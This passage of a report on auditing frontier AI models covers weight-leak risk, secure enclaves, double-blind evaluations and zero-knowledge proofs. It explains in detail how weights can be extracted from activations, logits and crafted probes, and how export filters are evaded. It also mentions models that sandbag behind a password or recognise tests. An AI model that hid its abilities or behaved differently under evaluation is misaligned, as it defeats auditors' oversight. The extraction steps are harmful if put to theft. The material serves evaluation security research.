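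The training data that was so useful in Anthropic's audit for a hidden objective is also risky to share. The taskforce rates access to it as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Even queries are rated a medium risk for theft, because someone could train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

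A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their examples don't necessarily come from audits. The ratings can help a developer decide where to put its controls, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular auditor will leak a model.

### How activations give away weights

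An auditor who never opens the model file may still be able to reconstruct parts of it from activations. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce a list of output numbers *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and outputs two, so *W* has four weights. The auditor records that the input (1, 1) gives (3, 2) and that (1, 2) gives (4, 5). Subtracting the first record from the second shows that (0, 1) would give (1, 3), which is the second column of *W*. Subtracting that result from the first record shows that (1, 0) would give (2, −1), which is the first column, so the auditor now has all four weights.

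The same method works for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a realistic size for a model with several billion weights. The auditor needs 4,096 independent inputs, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, and the matching outputs. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs are the columns of *Y*, then *Y* = *WX*, and the weights are:

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

The recording contains 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 34 million, which take up 67 megabytes at two bytes each. Every token the model processes supplies one input and one output, so 4,096 tokens could be enough to produce the recording. That is about 3,000 words of text, by RAND's rule of thumb of four tokens to three words.

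If the sample audit policy described earlier allowed auditors to export raw activations as well as charts and statistics, an auditor could export that much within two days under its 50-megabyte daily limit.

Real recordings are less exact than this example because computers round activations, and two-byte numbers keep at most about three significant digits. Rounding does the most harm when the inputs are nearly alike. If the two inputs above had been (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the auditor would have to divide the difference between the outputs by 0.01, which multiplies any rounding error by 100. The auditor can reduce the error by recording more inputs than necessary and finding the weights that best fit the recordings.

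The inputs may also vary in too few ways to reveal all of the layer's weights. An auditor who saw only inputs of the form (*a*, *a*) would learn the sum of each row of *W* but not the separate weights. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives a larger example from a toy network with a layer that took 64 numbers as input. The inputs varied in only eight independent ways, so 1,792 of the layer's 2,048 weights could have had other values without affecting the output.

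Gaps in the recording protect the developer less than they seem to. A thief doesn't need the true value of a weight that makes no difference on any input the model normally receives. The gaps matter only when the stolen copy is given inputs unlike the recorded ones, which is more likely if the auditor tested a narrow range of prompts.

Nonlinear steps are a bigger obstacle. Many networks follow a linear layer with a function that, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. An auditor who sees only the numbers after that step can tell from a zero that the original output wasn't positive, but can't tell its value. If the auditor can't see between the layers on either side of such a step, many different sets of weights can produce the same results. When Khilar enlarged a toy network by adding two units that cancelled each other out, its outputs stayed the same.

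The danger therefore depends on where the auditor records activations. Someone training a probe may need them from only one point in the network, which doesn't provide both the input and output of a weight matrix. An auditor who can read every linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for each layer's weights separately, as Galanopoulos and colleagues recognised with their genomic model. An auditor with access between these extremes could still train a new layer to imitate the recorded behaviour, but it would only approximate the original.

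### What outsiders recovered from outputs alone

Outsiders have recovered weights from commercial models without seeing any activations. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last layer, which turns hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far fewer hidden numbers than scores. In the original LLaMA models, for example, 4,096 to 8,192 hidden numbers produced 32,000 scores.

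Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives its three tokens the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. One prompt produces the scores (1, 2, 3) and another produces (2, 0, 2). Every later list of scores will be some combination of these two. The attacker counts the independent lists and learns that the model has two hidden numbers. With a real model, the attacker must send slightly more prompts than there are hidden numbers.

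The same lists also reveal the last layer's weights, though not uniquely. If the developer rotated all the model's hidden numbers and applied the opposite rotation in the last layer, every score would stay the same, so nobody could distinguish the two versions using only the scores. An auditor who can also read the hidden numbers can tell them apart.

Commercial services didn't return every token's score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues varied these adjustments to work out all the scores. For under $20, they extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost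 less than $2,000.

OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Comparing output scores requires the developer to give the auditor log-probabilities for every token, which makes the attack easy again for that auditor.

The loss would be limited to the last layer, which in the smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. Khilar argues that no method could recover the earlier layers from the outputs, because the outputs don't contain enough information to identify them. The argument rests on toy networks and isn't a proof for real language models. It also assumes the attacker sees only the outputs. An auditor with access to activations can start from a point much deeper in the network.

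### How the risk grows with the number of auditors

The earlier formula for leaks from several places can also include the risk that the developer already runs. If the model has a chance *d* of leaking from the developer in a given year and a chance *a* of leaking through each of *n* auditors, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ

The values in the table are made up. The developer's own risk is 5%, and each auditor adds either 1% or 0.1%. The higher figure might apply to an auditor that holds a decrypted copy, and the lower one to an auditor that works through a restricted interface.

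| Auditors | Chance of a leak if each adds 1% | Chance of a leak if each adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 22.3% | 6.9% |

In this example, ten auditors with restricted access add less risk than one auditor with a copy of the model. A developer that wants several independent opinions can therefore reduce its risk more by restricting auditors' access than by turning most of them away.

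Like the earlier formula, this one assumes that leaks are independent and that all the auditors are equally secure. It also assumes that each has access for the whole year. If several auditors share a cloud provider, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the table shows. A single weak auditor can raise that chance sharply, to 5.9% with nine auditors at 0.1% and one at 5%.

### Many employees already have access

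A developer's own staff may be a bigger danger than its auditors. If 500 employees can reach the weights, admitting five auditors raises the number of people with access by 1%. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres, though the case concerned hardware and software designs rather than weights.

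Auditors add proportionally more to the number of people with access if the developer restricts access among its own staff. At a developer with 20 authorised employees, five auditors would raise the number by 25%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

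The risk also depends on where the people with access work, not just on how many there are. Employees normally use the developer's machines, where the security team can monitor them and restrict what they copy. If an auditor has its own copy, the model is also on another network, under different administrators and perhaps subject to another country's laws. The Office of Personnel Management breach, in which attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor, shows that an outside connection can expose an organisation even when the contractor means no harm.

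Neither RAND nor Hurel and colleagues measured how much risk auditors add beyond that from employees. The argument that auditors add little is most convincing when they use the same restricted tools as employees, under the same monitoring. RAND says most work with weights doesn't require the freedom to read the whole file, so better tools could reduce the danger from both groups. A developer that lets hundreds of employees copy the weights freely has a weak case for refusing an auditor on security grounds, but sending the auditor a copy would still add a new risk.

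## Can a model be tested without the auditor receiving its weights?

An auditor can test a model through the developer's servers without receiving its weights. But the developer can then read the test questions, so the auditor may have to write new ones for the next model.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it needs from the other side, with *m* for the model's owner and *e* for the evaluator. The problem exists when:

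*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

Each party needs some of what the other keeps secret. An auditor who wants to study the model's internals needs the developer's secret weights. The developer may need to see the auditor's secret test questions. It has no direct use for them, but the easiest way to check that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits is to watch what the auditor types.

Auditors want to keep their test questions secret mainly because a model that has trained on them may answer from memory. A developer could cause this by accident if it included logged prompts in its next training set. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaked questions raised scores, by more in larger models. Some questions are also dangerous to disclose. For example,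 a test of hacking skill may contain information that would help a hacker.

An auditor may want to hide its methods as well as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. They suspect that Volkswagen needed detailed knowledge of the test procedure to write such precise software. An AI developer has an easier task because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place.

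Some developers promise not to keep a customer's prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

Letting the developer watch may make an audit more effective. After an early outside audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can give auditors more information and deeper access instead. The auditors may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but their findings will be more independent. An audit can probably keep most of the benefits of both the developer's help and the auditors' independence if the developer helps with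 tools and background beforehand but never sees the final questions.

The parties could also appoint a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and the weights could also leak from the intermediary. An enclave is meant to replace the intermediary with a machine.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that brings the model and the test together inside an enclave. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The audit then runs in up to three stages, each in a fresh enclave. The parties check each enclave's attestation report before they send it anything.

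In the optional preparation stage, the developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which quantises it so that it takes up less memory. The enclave hashes both versions and returns the smaller one to the developer in encrypted form. It also signs a statement linking the two hashes and publishes it in a transparency log, a record that anyone can check.

The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted code and questions. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated compartment that stops a malicious model or test from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then publishes a single overall result with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. In the paper's pseudocode, the enclave signs only the two hashes, apparently by oversight. Anyone building the system would need to have the enclave sign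 the result too, or somebody could attach a different result to a genuine attestation.

The last stage serves the model's users. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and compares its hash with that of the audited model. If the hashes differ, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer. This would catch a developer that swaps models after the audit, provided the developer is willing to serve users from enclaves.

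The preparation stage leaves a gap in that protection. Its attestation shows that the enclave made the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues allow the developer to serve the large model based on an audit of the small one. If compression weakens a dangerous ability, the audit will understate that ability in the large model.

### What the prototype cost

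Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, and stored each weight in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, XSum tests how well a model writes short summaries, and ToxicChat tests whether a model responds to users with toxic text.

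| | Enclave, four cores | No enclave, four cores | No enclave, L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by about 10% and roughly doubled the cost, because the team had to rent a larger machine to get the same four cores inside the enclave. Most of the remaining cost gap arises because the enclave had no GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

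At these rates, an audit that needs 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than 12 days in the enclave and cost $116. The GPU would finish in under three hours for $2.40. A regulator could easily afford the enclave, but the delay would be a problem if the developer plans to release the model next week. A larger model would take even longer. Schnabl and colleagues predict, but have not measured, that a version on GPUs with enclave support would cut the overhead to about five times.

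The enclave itself probably caused little of the 7.5-point loss on MMLU, since the same compressed model scored about as badly outside it. The GPU version stored its weights more precisely and could read longer inputs. On toxicity, the two versions differed by one answer, with 12 out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU. Compression therefore matters more for tests of capability than these toxicity results suggest, and an auditor looking for dangerous knowledge should insist on the full model.

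Everyone in this design has to trust the hardware maker, which for the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the weights and the questions in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak both.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

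Schnabl and colleagues used a public model and public benchmarks, so they didn't need two organisations to agree. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already run a pilot that did need such agreement in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot.

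GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation ran a server with OpenMined's PySyft software, and a third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Each party also published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real model or data. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for its inputs and outputs. Once both had approved them, their servers sent the model and the data to the enclave, which ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

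With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving. A longer test with a larger model would increase the share of time spent computing, but it would also give the reviewers more code to read.

The pilot hid GPT-2's weights but let the evaluator see its full architecture, which was harmless because OpenAI had published it years earlier. A company with an unpublished design would object to this, so OpenMined needed a way for one party to approve code that it could not fully read.

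### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google has not published. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

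MLCommons took its prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, on a machine whose Intel processor encrypts its memory.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

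1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report on its software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions. They can skip this when the model uses a standard interface.
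5. Each party uploads its secret assets and its code, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code, with an attestation that the hidden parts use only permitted functions. If satisfied, it approves.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

In its evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. The developer did not receive the prompts or the answers, and AVERI did not receive the weights.

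### Approving code with hidden parts

Steps 5 and 6 use redactions because the model's developer can't let the evaluator read the whole program, which would reveal the model's design. But if the evaluator approves code without reading it, that code might send the prompts to Google. The usual textbook example doesn't have this problem. Two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances can write a short program that compares two numbers, read it together and run it in an enclave.

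Trask and colleagues note that a complicated program is made of simple functions. For example, the code for adding two arrays of numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library, is public. The developer's secret is the order in which it combines thousands of such functions. A program called syft-restrict therefore checks that the hidden code inside the enclave calls only functions on an allow-list, none of which can use the network.

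Suppose two hidden blocks of code are checked against the list of allowed functions. The first multiplies two matrices, adds a third and replaces negative numbers with zero. All three functions are on the list, so the check passes, and the evaluator learns that the block does arithmetic but not which arithmetic. The second block does the same and then opens a network connection. That function isn't on the list, so the check fails, whatever the developer's reason for it.

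The evaluator can hide parts of its code in the same way, but the developer needs a stricter list of allowed functions for that code. Code that receives a model's weights can copy them into its result with simple arithmetic, without using the network. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that could leak the developer's intellectual property. Limiting the size and format of the result would also help.

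An allow-list can't show that the model behaves in the enclave as it does for customers, because hidden code could make the model more cautious using only permitted arithmetic. The evaluator would also want to compare the weights in the enclave with those in production, as in Attestable Audits, but the technical report on the Gemini pilot doesn't describe such a comparison.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

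In the Gemini pilot, the allow-list did not cover all of the code. Google's code for running the model uses its own versions of some functions, and Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering work. Some of the code could therefore be neither inspected nor checked against the allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, and so relied partly on Google's word that the unchecked code would not export the prompts.

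The enclave's operating system posed a similar problem. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, so an evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the system Google published. An outside party has also validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system from the published source and check that the result is identical.

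Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. They say that an enclave protects a user as long as the cloud provider and the hardware maker don't collude. That condition is less reassuring here than it would be with a neutral cloud provider, because Google was also the company from which AVERI and Singapore's institute wanted to hide their prompts.

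The protection was therefore uneven. Google had little to fear from the evaluators because it kept its weights on its own cloud and used its own software and verification service. The evaluators' prompts were better protected than they would have been over an ordinary connection to Google's servers, because Google would have had to defeat or misuse its own safeguards to read them. That protection still falls short of Google's claim in the announcement that it "cannot see" the prompts. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would remove much of the difference, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

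Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than their own measurements. They say the main burden is now the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code, but they don't report how long that took. The long-term aim is something like the padlock in a web browser, which tells users that a connection is secure without making them inspect the certificates. Participants in the 2024 pilot had asked for the same thing.

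Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and the team has not yet run the procedure on a cluster. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between a cluster's GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model even if the messages are encrypted.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help when testing models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model altered its own weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Attestation as they describe it wouldn't be enough for this, because the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads. A later change would go undetected unless something measured the software again.

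### No published scores

Google DeepMind's announcement, the technical report and OpenMined's account don't give safety scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the number of prompts the evaluators ran, or how often the model gave a harmful answer. The pilot is evidence that five organisations could complete the procedure, but the public can't use it to judge whether the model is safe or to check whether secret prompts produce worse scores than familiar ones. Worse scores on secret prompts would be the best argument for the extra effort.

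People from all five organisations (Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute) wrote the technical report. They are frank about the weak points, but an outside team has more reason to look for others.

All of these tests examined behaviour. In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators sent prompts and read answers, so they had black-box access with better secrecy. Schnabl and colleagues did the same with Llama. Nobody probed activations, steered the model or fine-tuned it, so a model like Cedar, which hid its ability behind a password in the sandbagging contest, would probably have gone undetected. The plaintext weights were inside the enclave, and white-box tools could in principle run there, but their results would reveal much more than a list of answers does.

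### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it ran a certain calculation on its secret weights, without revealing the weights. It requires no special hardware, so nobody has to trust an enclave's maker.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It can do this by combining the weights with a long random number and publishing a hash of the result. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, and the developer can't later claim to have committed to different weights. Without the random number, anyone could hash every public model and find out whether the developer had secretly used one of them.

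The developer and the auditor then agree on a calculation, such as running the model on 500 questions and counting the correct answers. The developer runs it on its own machines and publishes the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. One kind of proof, a zkSNARK, is short, and anyone can check it quickly without repeating the calculation.

To create the proof, the developer breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications and turns each one into an equation. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a secret weight *w* and adds a secret number *b*. With the input 4, the model outputs 14. If *m* is the hidden result of the multiplication, two equations must hold:

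*m* − 4*w* = 0

14 − *m* − *b* = 0

The secret values *w* = 3, *b* = 2 and *m* = 12 satisfy both equations. Suppose the developer falsely claims that the output was 15. The second equation then fails, because 15 − 12 − 2 is 1 instead of 0. Changing *m* to 13 would fix the second equation but break the first. The developer can't change *w* or *b* because it has already committed to them.

Checking every equation of a large model separately would take too long and reveal the secrets, so the checker combines the equations. It multiplies the left side of each equation, which should equal zero, by a random number and adds up the results. If all the equations hold, the total is zero. If the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as in the earlier example of splitting a key, a false claim has only a 1 in 97 chance of giving a total of zero. Real systems use enormous primes, which makes the chance negligible.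 The developer must fix all its hidden values before it learns the random numbers, and further cryptography lets the developer show that the total is zero without revealing the values that went into it.

This arrangement solves the developer's side of the problem well. The weights never leave the developer's machines, and no chip maker or cloud provider has to vouch for the result. If the developer later attached similar proofs to its model's answers, customers could check that the answers came from the audited model. The developer could also commit to its training data and prove how it trained the model, a kind of safeguard against hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss.

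Keeping the auditor's questions secret is harder. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two proposals from 2024, the zkSNARK evaluations of South and colleagues and the ZKAudit system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Both assume that the developer can see the whole audit, because the developer has to run the test to prove the result. An auditor can reduce the problem by revealing its questions only after the developer has published its commitment to a model. The developer then can't retrain that model to pass, but it can train the next one on the questions, so the auditor can use each set only once.

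Proofs also take far more computing power than the calculations they cover. Schnabl and colleagues describe the zkSNARK method as orders of magnitude slower than their own, though they didn't run the two side by side. The difference is plausible because a proof has to account for every multiplication the model performs. A model with eight billion weights performs about eight billion multiplications for each token, so a test with 500 answers of 200 tokens each requires about 800 trillion, not counting the prompts.

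### Why a proof is a poor fit for inspection

A zero-knowledge proof works well when the parties can state the question exactly in advance. For example, a regulator might require every new model to pass the same test, or want to know whether two services use the same weights. The developer can prepare the proof once, and anyone can check it.

An auditor looking for unknown faults rarely starts with a precise question. In the sandbagging contest, the investigators could choose each step based on the result of the last. With proofs, they would have to write each step as an exact calculation, agree with the developer on what its result may reveal, and wait for a new proof. If they fine-tuned the model, the proof would have to cover the training as well as the answers afterwards. An auditor who wants to look through activations for anything odd can't write that search as a calculation, and the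 developer may give away the weights by revealing the activations.

A valid proof can also certify a misleading score. In the same contest, the deception probes gave a false alarm about Baobab, one of the harmless models. A developer could have proved in zero knowledge that the committed weights produced the probe's high score, and an auditor who saw only that score could have concluded that Baobab was deceptive.

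## Can an auditor study a model's internals inside an enclave?

An auditor could probe or steer a model inside an enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot. The difficulty is letting the auditor learn something useful from the activations without leaking the weights.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, describes how an auditor could study a model's internals inside an enclave. It targets faults that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has only partly removed. The enclave holds the model, a standard set of instruments gives the auditor measurements instead of raw weights, and a controlled export path limits what can leave the enclave.

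Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has written a whitepaper on a similar architecture. Its earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), argued that outside evaluations of general-purpose models must go beyond black-box tests. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the whitepaper's design and the first measurements of its cost. The article appeared on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves for the test and so has an interest in a good result.

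A working design would make white-box access, the deepest level, easier to justify. Charnock and colleagues consider this level, which they call AL3, suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

### Four instruments

Pour Demain's design gives the auditor four tools. They include activation capture and steering, which work as they do outside an enclave, and input gradients, which show the parts of a prompt that most influenced the answer.

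The fourth, expert-routing analysis, applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. GLM-5.1, the model in Pour Demain's test, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, according to the Clore.ai guide *GLM-5.1 (744B MoE, #1 SWE-Bench Pro)*. If a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, an auditor could check whether questions about those pathogens still go to the same experts as they did before the removal.

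All four can give away secrets if the auditor sees the raw readings. Steering is a good example because it lets the auditor choose a layer's input. Suppose the auditor records a linear layer's output for an input *x*, adds a pattern *v* and records the output again. Subtracting the first output from the second gives:

*W*(*x* + *v*) − *Wx* = *Wv*

If *v* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, *Wv* is the first column of the weight matrix. By choosing *v* this way, the auditor no longer has to rely on ordinary text to produce enough different inputs. Gradients can reveal just as much. In the earlier example with four weights, the gradient of the first output with respect to the two inputs is (2, 1), the first row of the matrix.

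The interface therefore has to process the readings before the auditor sees them. The last column of this table suggests what it could return.

| Instrument | Raw reading | Safer result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Thousands of numbers per token | One probe score per prompt |
| Steering | Activations after the change | The model's answers with and without the change |
| Expert routing | The experts chosen for every token | How similar the choices are for two groups of prompts |
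| Input gradients | A list of numbers for every token | The words of the prompt, ranked by influence |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim about pathogens and has already trained a probe inside the enclave to detect knowledge about them in the model's activations. A request could then pass through the system as follows.

1. The auditor writes a request that names the instrument, the point in the network (after layer 40, say), the probe and 2,000 prompts. It asks for one score per prompt.
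2. The auditor's computer checks the enclave's attestation, including the hash of the model. It then encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it, which keeps the prompts secret from the developer.
3. The instrument interface compares the request with the agreed rules. It would refuse a request for the activations themselves.
4. The model processes the prompts. After layer 40, a short piece of code called a hook copies the activations to another part of the enclave's memory.
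5. The probe turns each prompt's activations into a score between 0 and 1, and the program deletes the activations.
6. The export filter checks that the result contains 2,000 scores, rounds them to two decimal places and deducts them from the auditor's allowance.
7. The enclave signs the scores together with hashes of the model, the program and the request, and sends them to the auditor. A log records which instrument the auditor used and how much data left.

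The scores alone aren't enough to answer the question, so the auditor would also run the probe on harmless biology questions, to find out how often it raises false alarms, and on a version of the model from before the removal, if the developer supplies one.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three options for where to put the facility. They differ in who has to trust whom, so a developer that rejects one may accept another. Whoever runs the machines has physical access to them and can switch them off. If the developer runs them, the weights stay on its premises, but the auditor has to bring secret prompts to the developer's hardware. The prompts are safer if an outside body runs the machines, but the developer then has to send its weights elsewhere.

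### Why a limit in gigabytes is not enough

The proposal is meant to cap the risk that an auditor extracts the model, not eliminate it. The simplest way to do this is to limit how much data can leave the enclave, but the same number of bytes can be harmless or very revealing.

If the parties allow the auditor to export 1 gigabyte, that is enough for 500 million numbers at two bytes each. If those numbers are raw activations from the inputs and outputs of the model's linear layers, the auditor can solve for the weights. The earlier example needed 67 megabytes to recover a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, so 1 gigabyte is enough for 14 such matrices. Together they contain about 235 million weights, or 3% of a model with eight billion.

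A gigabyte of probe scores contains 500 million numbers, each a weighted sum of 4,096 activations. The individual activations can't be recovered from that sum, just as a total of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 4 and 6. More scores from the same probe show how the sum varies between texts, but they still don't reveal the activations behind it.

That protection disappears if the auditor can keep changing the probe. A probe that multiplies the first activation by 1 and all the others by 0 returns the first activation unchanged. With 4,096 such probes, one for each activation, the auditor gets them all, and the export filter can't distinguish them from ordinary scores. Banning these probes wouldn't help, because any 4,096 linearly independent probes give the auditor enough equations to solve for every activation.

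| Export | Size | What a dishonest auditor could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations around linear layers | 1 GB | 14 weight matrices |
| Scores from one fixed probe | 1 GB | The behaviour of one weighted sum |
| Scores from 4,096 probes at each point | 1 GB | The same 14 matrices |
| The data key | 32 bytes | The whole model, given the encrypted file |

Averages have a similar weakness. An auditor who requests the average over 1,000 prompts and the average over 999 of them can work out the value for the missing prompt. Rounding the averages makes that value less accurate.

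A better export rule would limit which points in the network the auditor can read, how many different probes the auditor can use at each point, and how precise the results are. In the request above, each score has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries less than seven bits. All 2,000 scores carry at most 1.7 kilobytes, however the auditor designs the request. Extracting the 67 megabytes for one matrix would take about 40,000 requests, enough that someone should notice. A 32-byte key would still fit in the results of one request, so the analysis program must have no way to read the key.

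Filters that check content as well as size already exist for simpler data. Google's developer documentation describes one for programs running in enclaves. It strips out everything except performance measurements whose names were declared in advance and whose labels can take only a few values. An audit filter could treat probe scores the same way, although it is harder to decide which scores are safe to release than which performance statistics are.

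### What the enclave costs

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and read its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Ordinary use of the model took 6.7% longer inside the enclave than outside it. With vllm-lens's hooks attached, the model took 33.4% longer inside than outside.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33 to 38% for GLM-5.1, but in their table the 38.3% is for another model, which they don't name. The timings in seconds are also for that model.

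| Setup | Unnamed model, no enclave | Unnamed model, enclave | Added by enclave, unnamed model | Added by enclave, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step by step, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Step by step, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The cause is how the computer's main processor controls the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of separate instructions. The program that runs the model, vLLM, normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. A hook is Python code, which the replay would skip, so vllm-lens turns the recording off and the processor has to send every instruction separately.

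In an enclave, each of those instructions must cross an encrypted link. The GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so everything passes, encrypted, through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. Once the data is on the GPU, the arithmetic runs at practically full speed. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) measured the delay on the newer B300 chip. Issuing one instruction took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode. If a token needs 1,000 instructions, that adds about 19 milliseconds, whereas a replay adds the extra delay only once.

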